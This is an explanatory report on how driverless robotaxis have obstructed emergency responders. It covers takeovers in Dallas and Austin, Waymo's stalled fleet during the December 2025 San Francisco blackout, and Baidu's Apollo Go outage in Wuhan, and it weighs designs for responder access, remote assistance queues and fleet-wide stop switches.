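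It is also hard to tell whether a driverless car is about to move. Tesla warns that a stationary car may still be in autonomous mode. When that mode is off, the hazard lights generally flash at about twice the normal rate, a difference a responder could easily miss in a street full of flashing lights. Kodiak, a driverless truck company, uses a clearer sign. Flashing amber beacons mean the truck is immobilised.

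Responders have many such procedures to learn. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 plans from 16 companies in February. Since then, Texas has begun requiring every commercial operator to file one, according to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). Waymo says on its *First Responders* page that it has trained more than 35,000 people at over 150 agencies. It also publishes a second guide for its newer vehicle, the Ojai.

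### Dallas: three and a half minutes

On 28 May 2026, a takeover in Dallas went less smoothly. After a gas explosion destroyed an apartment building and killed three people, Deputy Constable Jonathan Banda found an empty Waymo sideways in a street that fire engines needed. *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (KERA News, 2026) describes what his body camera recorded.

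Banda repeatedly told the car to go forward and reached inside to grab the steering wheel before the car connected him to an assistant. He explained that there was a fire around the corner. The assistant replied "One second", and more than 30 seconds later said that the system seemed to have a problem. Banda offered to move the car himself. The assistant said he first needed Banda's agency and badge number. Banda objected, then got in and drove the car out of the street. The encounter took about three and a half minutes.

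Waymo replied that the car had been completing a three-point turn and yielding to traffic, and that the street "remained clear" for other vehicles. But a fire engine needs more room than a car, so it might not have been able to get through. Banda said an engine carrying hoses was coming down the street when the assistant released the car to him, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*.

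The identity check caused only part of the delay. Banda also waited while the car connected him to the assistant and the assistant tried to fix the problem. If the assistant had asked for the badge number during that attempt, Banda could have taken over as soon as it failed.

The check also seems to have offered limited protection against impostors. Someone could invent a badge number, and KERA does not report that the assistant confirmed Banda's with his agency. Calling the agency would have made the check stronger but slower. The assistant may have had better evidence from the car's cameras, which Waymo's staff can watch through, because a uniformed deputy at the window is harder to fake than a number. A badge number is still useful as a record of who took the car, but the assistant could have asked for it after releasing the controls.

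Training may explain some of the difference between the two cities. The Austin officer went straight to the code on the car, while Banda began by giving it spoken orders. Dallas city officials had told the Tribune in March that they were still working out their protocols, although Banda worked for the county. Two cases are too few to show how much time training saves.

### Vehicles without a steering wheel

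Neither officer could have driven a Zoox robotaxi away, because it has no steering wheel. Only a remote operator or Zoox's support team at the scene can switch off its autonomous mode, according to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025).

Zoox provides several features that help responders reach passengers and find out what the car is doing, but none lets responders move it. Responders can speak to a remote operator without a phone, through an audio system in the doors. Lights on the body are green when the car is in autonomous mode. A button on the outside opens the doors unless the car has crashed or developed a fault, in which case a responder can break the glass and pull an emergency handle.

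If the 5,842-pound robotaxi cannot move under its own power, a crew has to tow it. They chock two wheels, attach straps to the suspension, line up a flatbed truck and put wheeled skates under all four tyres before winching the vehicle aboard. The skates are necessary because even Zoox's team at the scene cannot release the parking brake. Zoox doesn't estimate how long this takes, but the wait for a suitable truck alone could easily exceed the three and a half minutes in Dallas.

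The quickest fallback is to push the robotaxi aside with the push bumper on a police car. Zoox accepts this if none of its support staff are available at the scene. It warns that pushing may damage the sensors, but in an emergency, clearing the road matters more.

Trainees at a session in Las Vegas asked whether first responders could shut off a Zoox vehicle manually and were told that they could not yet, but that Zoox was working on it, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Tens of Thousands of US Emergency Workers Trained*. A shut-off switch would make the vehicle safer to approach, but to clear a road, responders would also need a way to release the brake or drive the vehicle slowly, perhaps with a plug-in controller.

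On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at a fire in Las Vegas and braked hard, which led the company to recall the software in 105 vehicles, as reported in The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. Nobody was hurt. But if a Zoox stalled in the smoke, firefighters could not get in and drive it out, because it has no fixed steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's Cybercab has the same limitation.

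### Why companies guard the controls

If anyone could drive a robotaxi away, a thief could steal it, and a kidnapper could take over an occupied car and drive its passenger somewhere dangerous. Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026) describes a lawful use of control over where passengers go. Waymo alerted the police in San Mateo about teenagers accused of drinking and firing water bead guns during a ride, and the car waited in a car park until officers arrived.

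Hostile people do approach these cars. Someone shot at another Waymo in Austin while it was carrying a passenger, according to the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Impedes Emergency Response and Is Shot at During Austin Shootings* (2026). The passenger was unhurt, but would have been in more danger if the attacker had been able to order the car to stop. Zoox's remote operators can play a recorded warning, labelled "Bad Actor", that tells people to keep away because the vehicle is recording them.

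Even a control that only stops the car can cause problems. Waymo's cars will not drive with a door open, so responders can easily hold one still, but a careless passenger can also strand one. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* reports that tow truck drivers can earn more than $20 for closing a Waymo's door. That problem is tolerable for a safety feature that needs no phone, though a prankster could use the feature to block a street.

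In Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026), Matt McElearney, a captain in Austin's fire department, calls for rules that give first responders more authority to "take control" in emergencies, and for cybersecurity rules to keep bad actors from taking over the vehicles. These aims conflict only if the car cannot distinguish a responder from an attacker, so it matters a great deal how responders prove who they are.

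### Four ways to give responders access

Companies could let responders in by remote release, a code, a physical key or a control that anyone can use. Only the times for remote release come from real incidents. The other entries are estimates based on how each method would work.

| Method | Speed | Risk of abuse | Need for a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote unlocking and release | About 90 seconds after the officer arrived in Austin; about three and a half minutes in Dallas | Low if staff can recognise impostors | Complete |
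| Code entered at the car | Seconds, plus the time to obtain the code | High for a fixed code, lower for one that changes | None for a fixed code; a radio is enough for a changing one |
| Physical key | Seconds, if the responder is carrying it | High if a lost or copied key opens many cars | None |
| Open stop control | Seconds | Nuisance stops, but not theft | None |

Remote release lets a person look at the scene and refuse a suspicious request, but it depends on someone answering. In San Francisco in December 2025, the company's hotline could not keep up. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) reports that California now requires operators to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. But a prompt answer does not guarantee a prompt release. In Dallas, the assistant was already on the line for much of the delay.

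A fixed code would not stay secret for long if thousands of responders knew it, so a changing code would be safer. The car and the emergency dispatch centre could each calculate the same short-lived code from a shared secret and the time, as banking apps do, and the dispatcher could read it out over the radio. This would work during a phone outage and suit firefighters, who generally do not carry phones at a fire. But the dispatch centre would have to guard the secrets for every company's cars, and a breach could expose a whole fleet.

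A physical key would be faster still, but a department could not easily cancel a stolen one without changing every car's lock. Officers would also need to have the key with them. A key would make more sense if it released the car only for slow, short movements.

A stop control that anyone can use has the best balance of speed and risk when a car is moving towards people or equipment. Waymo and Tesla already provide something close to this, since opening a door prevents their cars from driving autonomously. But the responder must first open a door, and may have to break a window if the car is locked. A button on the outside would be quicker, but an attacker could also use it to trap a passenger.

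Combining these methods would work better than using any one alone. Anyone at the scene could stop an empty car. A responder with a changing code could then drive it at up to 10 mph for a few hundred feet, without waiting for the company. At that speed a car covers 100 feet in about seven seconds, enough to clear most streets but of little use to a thief. Staff could watch through the cameras and lift the limit once they had confirmed the responder's identity.

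Occupied cars need a stricter rule, because a mistake could give an attacker control of a car with a passenger inside. The company should normally confirm the responder's identity and speak to the passenger before releasing the controls. The Waymo in Dallas was empty and the one in Austin had not yet picked up its rider, so a looser rule for empty cars would have allowed a faster release in both cases.

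Firefighters and ambulance crews should have the same access as police, since they are often the ones blocked. In Austin, the ambulance crew had to find another route, and a police officer moved the car. Tesla's requirement to show a badge to a camera suits police officers better than firefighters in protective gear. Bystanders should not be able to drive the cars, though one man in the Austin video suggested getting into the Waymo. In most emergencies they could still help by stopping a moving car or calling the company.

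Motional's (2026) plan for Nevada avoids much of the identity problem by making the first point of contact an employee in the front seat or in a car following directly behind. That employee can see who is asking and act without a phone call. This is practical for a small fleet but removes much of the saving from driverless operation, so it is unlikely to suit a company with thousands of cars.

A person can also take the wheel of only one car at a time. At the Austin officer's pace of about 90 seconds per car, one person would have needed about seven and a half minutes to clear five Waymos from the corner of Sixth and Guadalupe. A larger group would need more officers, or remote staff who could move several cars at once.

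## San Francisco, December 2025: too many cars asked for help at once

On the evening of 20 December 2025, so many Waymos in San Francisco needed help that the company's remote staff could not keep up. A fire had damaged a substation owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the city's electricity supplier. Smart Cities Dive reported that the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city, and officials advised residents to stay home.

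Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the ADS sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent before going, and the car waited for the answer. This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive faster than the agents could answer them, and some cars remained stopped at dark junctions.

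The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator (CPUC), a filing by the city's transport agency (SFMTA), and the mayor's text messages. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the messages for an article that appears in Mass Transit as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo blocking traffic |
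| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that has stopped an ambulance |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the same fire |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
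| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that "all locations are clear" |

### Cars, stoppages and retrievals

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos spent some time in the blackout area and had 1,593 stoppages there. The CPUC defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

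The larger figure, 1,593, is the number of stoppages, or nearly two per car on average. Some accounts treat it as the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transport agency, wrote of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis", and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described it similarly. That cannot be right if only 829 cars were in the area, and a company spokesperson also gave The Voice of San Francisco a rounded version of that figure.

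Not all of the stoppages happened at dark traffic lights, either. Waymo said the total includes ordinary delays, such as waiting behind another vehicle, and that only an expert review could show whether a stopped car had needed remote help. But the total also doesn't show how long the cars stood still, because a two-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one. If each stoppage had lasted only two minutes, they would have added up to about 53 hours.

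More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, some of which had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two more. SFCTA's count was similar, with at least 63 retrievals in all.

Waymo and SFMTA disagree more about how often first responders moved the cars. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved. SFMTA found at least four such incidents in the city's records, which makes four the better minimum, and thought the true number was probably much higher because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

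SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven, stopped Waymos blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. SFMTA acknowledged that it is hard to separate the disruption the cars caused from what the blackout would have caused anyway.

### The hotline jammed too

When remote assistance fell behind, city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes, which is still a long time for a dispatcher in a blackout. The city's 911 operators received about 40% more calls than usual that day.

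The ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. for an address near Seventh and Natoma Streets, and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. SFMTA put the ambulance's delay at 40 minutes but did not report what happened to the patient.

At 5:32 p.m., firefighters set out for a burning building near Grant Avenue. The city sent driverless car companies a message to avoid the area, and a second message five minutes later. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo fully blocked Grant Avenue and stopped another crew. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

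Mayor Daniel Lurie reached Waymo faster by texting its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. He sent five messages in three hours, listing places where cars were blocking the road, and the two also spoke by phone. This got around the queue, but a city cannot plan on its mayor reporting stuck cars one at a time. In an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

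Waymo's own fleet control had the most power to intervene, but suspending the service only prevented new trips and did not free the cars already waiting at junctions. Reports to the city peaked in the two hours after the suspension. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, told a city hearing that the company had not cancelled trips in progress because its protocol was to get passengers safely to their destinations. Empty cars could not all drive straight back because they would have met more dark signals on the way. Waymo had them pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

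An earlier suspension would probably have helped. Waymo had been recalling some cars since about 3 p.m. because of power failures at its own buildings, but it told the Chronicle at 4 p.m. that it was still serving the city. It took almost an hour to suspend the service after requests surged, partly because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

### How the queue grows

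Waymo has not published how many requests its agents received or how quickly they answered. An example with invented numbers shows how a modest shortage of staff can produce long waits. Suppose 70 agents, about Waymo's normal number on duty worldwide, each answer two requests a minute. If 200 requests arrive every minute and the agents clear 140, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After 10 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait 600 ÷ 140, or about 4.3 minutes.

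Within the first five minutes, the wait passes two minutes, and from then on each car that requests help would record a stoppage. This happens even though the agents are working at full speed and requests exceed their capacity by only 43%.

This example is too pessimistic in one respect. A car waiting at one junction cannot reach another, so requests would become less frequent as more cars stopped. Suppose a fleet of 829 cars sends 200 requests a minute when all are moving and proportionally fewer when some are waiting. The queue would then level off at about 250 cars, each waiting just under two minutes, including the time it takes to get an answer.

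But requests can take longer to resolve in a traffic jam. An agent may tell a car to cross a junction that is already full, and the car may then have to ask again. If agents needed one minute per request instead of half a minute, the queue would level off at about 540 cars, and each would wait nearly eight minutes, more than four times as long.

Stopped cars also block one another. Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat every car as a separate case. An agent who answers the fifth car in a line can do nothing until someone frees the first. Smith also suspected that the industry has poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays longer than a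 staff shortage alone would.

Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connections or rejected everything the agents advised. Waymo instead blames the backlog, which fits with over 96% of the stoppages ending with the car driving on. Lost connections may still have contributed, since Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) reports that the power failure also knocked out cellular networks. A cellular outage would be a different problem from the one in Wuhan three months later, when a company's system failed and its cars stopped.

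### When every car is cautious at once

When one car encounters a dark traffic light, asking for confirmation is sensible because the ADS may have misread the signal. If the light is working but the car cannot detect it, cross traffic may have a green light and no reason to stop. A collision would be much worse than a few seconds' wait for a human to look.

That reasoning assumes an agent is free. If 1% of 829 cars ask for help in the same minute, the agents receive about eight requests. If a quarter of the cars ask, they receive about 207, more than the 70 agents in the example could answer. A blackout makes this likely because it presents the same problem to every car in the area. Each precautionary question takes up agents' time that a car blocking an ambulance may need.

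Waymo introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and said they had worked in smaller outages. According to Axios, Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas told a federal safety forum that the usual safeguard had been counterproductive in this blackout.

The usual measures of a car's safety also don't cover this harm. A Waymo waiting at a junction is unlikely to hit anyone, and its passengers are in little immediate danger, but it can harm the people it holds up, including patients waiting for an ambulance. Testing one car at a time would not have revealed the problem, because the same car with the same software behaves well when the agents are not busy.

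Following the Cruise crash, Koopman proposed that a car should wait for approval before moving after a collision. This rule would not normally cause the same surge of requests, because collisions rarely happen to hundreds of cars in the same hour, though an earthquake might be an exception. Where a car waits also matters, because stopping in the middle of a dark junction delays everyone, while stopping at the kerb before it would delay only the passenger.

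Smith also argues that Level 3 may be a better label than the industry's Level 4 for a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

### Can the remedies work?

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an alert that warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights. It had also built a way to mark part of a city as blacked out, so that cars treat dark lights there as expected. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said at the March hearing that cars told of a regional outage "don't even need to reach out" to remote assistance at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

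This is the most promising change because it removes requests instead of answering them faster. In the example, cutting requests by 30% would reduce them to the 140 a minute that the agents can handle. Trusting the ADS more during a known blackout also makes sense. A light that looks dark is then probably dark, so a human check adds less than on an ordinary day, when the car may have misread a working light.

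The change depends on someone promptly marking the right area and on the message reaching the cars, which may be difficult if the phone network is failing. Drutchas described a further step that partly addresses this, in which a car that gets no reply at a dark light "should sort of trust its opinion and proceed". But the human check presumably caught some errors, and Waymo has not said how many. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and argued that the jams could have been resolved if the cars could have proceeded without the extra check.

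Extra staff would help with emergencies that Waymo has not foreseen, where it cannot simply tell the cars what to do, but they must arrive quickly. In the simple version of the example, 30 more agents would stop the backlog from growing but would not reduce it. If 600 cars were already waiting, Waymo would need 130 agents, almost twice the normal number, to clear them in 10 minutes. Waymo would have to train the extra agents beforehand and pay to keep them available, though it would rarely need them. Jain told supervisors, the city's legislators, that Waymo could increase remote assistance to match demand. Cooper said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added.

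Triage, or handling the most urgent requests first, costs much less. Suppose 20 of the 600 waiting cars are blocking emergency vehicles. If agents answer in order of arrival, each of those 20 could wait more than four minutes. If agents take them first, they could handle all 20 within about a minute, and the other cars would wait only slightly longer. Waymo told the hearing that it was creating such a system. The system would have to identify which cars are in the way, and it would need reports from the city to do so, because a car may not detect an ambulance stuck three vehicles behind it.

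Those reports need a separate line, with staff who are not diverted to remote requests. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the responder hotline, so remote assistance and its backup were slow at the same time. The company has since given hotline staff more training. California now requires an answer within 30 seconds, but that would not always be enough, because remote operators sometimes cannot move the car, as Patrick Rabbitt of the fire department told the supervisors.

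The city's emergency and fire departments also wanted their messages about areas to avoid to go directly into Waymo's software. Cooper would not commit to this at the hearing. A direct feed might have kept the car off Grant Avenue if the first message had reached it in time, but it would not have solved the problem of dark traffic lights.

### What Waymo admitted and what it withheld

Waymo apologised at the Board of Supervisors committee hearing on 2 March 2026. Cooper said the company "takes full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening" and called its delay in contacting the city unacceptable. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the emergency department, complained that the city's responders had become "default roadside assistance" for Waymo. Company representatives agreed that responders should not have to do this work.

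At a CPUC conference on January 9, Waymo's representative refused to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, after a judge reprimanded the company for refusing, Waymo disclosed the 829 cars and 1,593 stoppages. It called the disclosure a voluntary exception that did not affect its other confidentiality claims.

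At the March hearing, Waymo still declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators it had relative to its fleet size, or when it would have more capacity. Its representatives confirmed that it had about 70 agents worldwide, but that figure does not show how many were free to help San Francisco on the night of the stoppages. The durations matter most to the city because, without them and the locations, its planners cannot tell whether the stoppages were mostly brief waits on side streets or long blockages near fire stations.

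Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address in its current rulemaking. SFMTA disagreed and asked regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, and exercises with city agencies to test those plans. Such exercises could measure what Waymo has not published, including how long a request waits when several hundred cars ask for help at once.

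In May 2026, the CPUC's staff asked Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams, operational measures and messages to riders. California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that the staff found the answer responsive and approved a large expansion of the service on 14 August. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the staff replied that safe operation on public roads was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles. The staff's review established that Waymo had procedures but did not show that they would work under load.

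### Fireworks and floods

No later blackout of similar size appears to have tested Waymo's changes, but other events have strained the fleet. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks show in the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that some waited so long that trucks towed them away. KQED (2026) reported that more than 30 blocked the show's only parking area for hours.

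The traffic lights were not the problem, so marking a blackout on a map would not have helped. Many people in the area lost phone service, and Koopman told ABC7 that a car without communications cannot get help. He added that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, so "if 100 cars all get stuck at the same time", there are not enough people to free them. ABC7's report does not establish how many of the cars were waiting for remote help and how many were in the same jam as everyone else. The evening is therefore better evidence that the fleet can still clog a neighbourhood's streets than that December's queue of help requests had returned.

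Lurie wrote to California's transport secretary about both events, arguing that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough."

In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several of its cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. With more storms forecast the following week, Waymo suspended the whole service from 4 a.m. on 23 November, as Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines*. A car parked in its depot does not need a remote agent, so withdrawing cars early avoids the queue for remote help. But it leaves passengers without the service for as long as the warning lasts, and it would not help in an earthquake, which would knock out the traffic lights while the cars were still on the road.

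## Wuhan, March 2026: a fleet stops in traffic when a system fails

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China, some in the traffic lanes of elevated expressways. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu. The police blamed a "system failure", and many passengers struggled to reach anyone at the company. In San Francisco three months earlier, Waymo's cars could still send requests for help, but the requests had to wait in a queue.

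The count comes from a traffic officer in a video by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Baidu had hundreds of cars in the city and does not appear to have disclosed what share stopped, so some may have kept running.

### Up to two hours in a traffic lane

Police began receiving calls about blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The first cars had probably stopped some minutes earlier. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that a passenger surnamed Zhou boarded at about 8:30 and said her car stopped more than ten minutes later.

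Another passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped, with trucks speeding past on both sides. The system disconnected his calls from the rear-seat screen. He eventually reached customer service by telephone hotline, waited nearly an hour for the specialist it promised, and then called the police. Traffic officers arrived with an Apollo Go driver at about 11 p.m., after he had spent about two hours in the car. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that the app showed his trip as active throughout. About 30 minutes after the stop, an automated voice in the car attributed it to a "network issue".

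Accounts differ on whether the car's SOS system helped Lu. He told City News Service that it was useless, but Wang reports that he said the car pulled off the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. Both could be true if the system failed at first and worked later. If the car did pull over by itself, it was still able to drive and had stayed in traffic because it had no instruction to move. This would also mean that Apollo Go could reach at least one stopped car that evening.

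A third passenger, stuck on an expressway, needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, which told him to stay in the car. After an hour he asked the police for help, and they found someone to move the car out of danger, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026). On-scene takeover worked in his case, but someone had to reach the car first.

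One passenger got out more easily. A message on the car's screen said staff would arrive within five minutes, Taipei Times (2026) reported. Nobody had come after ten minutes, so the passenger pressed the SOS button. A customer service agent answered in under 20 seconds, blamed a network fault and suggested getting out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The door opened normally.

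The traffic officer said the doors of the stopped cars could be opened, but heavy traffic made some passengers reluctant to leave. On an expressway, passengers had to either walk through fast traffic or stay in a stationary car that another driver might hit. There were at least three crashes, according to Futurism's *Reality Brake Check*, which summarises a WIRED investigation. One driver said he hit a stopped robotaxi after the car in front of him swerved around it, leaving him little time to react. Another driver's dashcam recorded at least 16 stopped robotaxis in 90 minutes. Police reported no injuries.

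A promise to send someone within five minutes may be realistic when one car breaks down. But if a driver needs half an hour to reach and move each one, 25 drivers would take two hours to clear 100 cars. Baidu has not said how many people it sent.

### No published cause

The police described "system failure" as a preliminary finding. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. By early September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed, according to FintecDaily.

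The most common explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian News that this was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. The "network" messages to passengers fit this explanation, although a customer service agent might blame the network for many kinds of fault. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that either a communication problem or a software flaw had triggered a "safe stop". In July, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* stated as fact that a lost cloud connection had made the cars stop where they were, but it named no source.

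Simultaneous stops suggest a fault in something the cars share. The cause could be the network connection, but it could also be a bad software update, an error in their map or a mistaken command from Baidu's servers. Apollo Go had already suspended service once, in August 2024, because of a map fault.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the connection failed, the cars needed a better response to losing it. If the servers sent a mistaken order, Baidu needed better checks on what it sent. Each car's log of the last message it received before stopping could probably show which fault occurred.

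### China freezes new permits

Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April. Early reports that it was resuming were premature. On 14 April three ministries called for a nationwide campaign of self-inspection and correction, according to Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026).

Later that month, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, which prevented companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting new pilot projects or expanding to more cities (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The reported freeze limited growth but did not order existing fleets in other cities off the road. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses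 over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) notes that San Francisco's blackout, by contrast, led to a software update from Waymo but no federal regulation.

The authorities have since begun to lift the freeze. In July, Bloomberg's sources said that some cities were gradually issuing permits again after an industry-wide review ended in late June. One of the first permits went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

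Wuhan residents saw Apollo Go cars on the streets again from early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, passengers could order rides in three districts, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The service avoided the busy city centre, and some users in one of the districts waited a long time without getting a car. On 18 August, Apollo Go updated its terms to list network faults, lost communication, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride.

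China's new safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles may do more. The government issued it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It specifies when a car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre and how to carry it out, according to Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). ifeng reported that the June draft required a car to respond reasonably by itself when communication was unstable or remote assistance failed. If the final standard keeps that requirement, it addresses the failure that most press accounts blame for the outage.

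Cities are adding their own rules. Shanghai's rules, in force since 30 October, require an operator to send staff to an immobilised driverless test or demonstration vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. They also require one remote safety officer per car by default, though the authorities may allow one for every three cars. Remote officers cannot help a car they have no connection to, so the 15-minute rule would matter more than the staffing ratio in an outage like Wuhan's.

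### Four ways to respond to a lost connection

Mobile connections often drop, for example in tunnels, so a car that stopped at every interruption would be a hazard. Designers have to decide how long the car should wait for the connection to return and what the car should do if it doesn't.

| Response | What the car must do alone | What remote staff can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in its lane | Brake smoothly and warn the traffic behind | Move the car out of the way |
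| Pull over | Change lanes and find a safe place to stop | Choose a better place or move the car later |
| Finish the trip | Handle everything on the remaining route, including problems it would normally refer to staff | Stop or redirect the car before it arrives |
| Drive to a depot | Drop off any passenger, then handle a possibly longer route | Stop or redirect the car for even longer |

Stopping in the lane requires the least from the car. It is the right choice if the car can no longer steer or detect its surroundings, but a poor one for a working car on an expressway. Zhu argued that cars like those in Wuhan should ideally pull over, and several American companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles do so after losing their connection.

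The car may be unable to pull over on an elevated road without a shoulder, so it may need to drive to an exit before stopping. If its software allowed it to drive for three minutes without a connection, at 40 mph it could reach an exit up to two miles away.

Finishing the trip would be better for most passengers and would leave no car for a crew to collect. But it would be dangerous if the car had another fault. If Baidu's staff had discovered that their cars were failing to detect pedestrians, they could not have stopped a car that was still driving without a connection. Driving to a depot prolongs that risk, though it eventually gets the car off the road. If a whole fleet headed for the same depot, the cars could also block the streets around it.

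A car that can drive longer without a connection is less likely to strand its passenger, but it may also spend longer out of reach of remote staff. A sensible compromise is to let the car drive only to the first safe stopping place, within a fixed time limit, and to block new passengers until the connection returns.

Passengers and police also need controls that work without a network. A pull-over button that didn't first have to contact a server or call centre might have got Lu off the carriageway much sooner. Police would need a way to drive the car without waiting for the company to release it. In Wuhan, they had to find someone to drive it, and the public accounts do not explain how that person took control.

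### A switch that stops every car

Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) argues that centralised cloud systems make robotaxis especially vulnerable to mass shutdowns. But an operator has good reason to want a central way to stop its fleet. When a fault makes cars drag pedestrians or pass stopped school buses, every car with the same software may be dangerous, and contacting the cars one at a time would take too long.

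Engineers can build such a switch in two ways. In the first, cars keep driving until they receive an order to stop, so they also keep driving if a failed connection prevents the order from reaching them. In the second, cars stop when they no longer receive a regular signal from the server. An intruder then cannot keep a dangerous fleet moving by blocking the order to stop, but a broken server stops the cars just as a deliberate shutdown would.

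If the press accounts are right, Baidu's cars in Wuhan behaved as if they had the second kind of switch, whether or not the company's engineers thought of it that way. A single failure could both stop the cars and leave the company unable to help them.

An example with invented numbers shows why a shared failure is worse than many separate ones. Suppose each of 1,000 cars loses its own connection for one hour in every 10,000. At any moment there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one car is out of contact, and a small crew can usually handle that. Now suppose all 1,000 cars depend on one server, which also fails for one hour in every 10,000. The cars lose the same total time, but they all lose contact at once, about once every 14 months if each failure lasts an hour. An operator is unlikely to keep enough crews on duty to handle that many cars.

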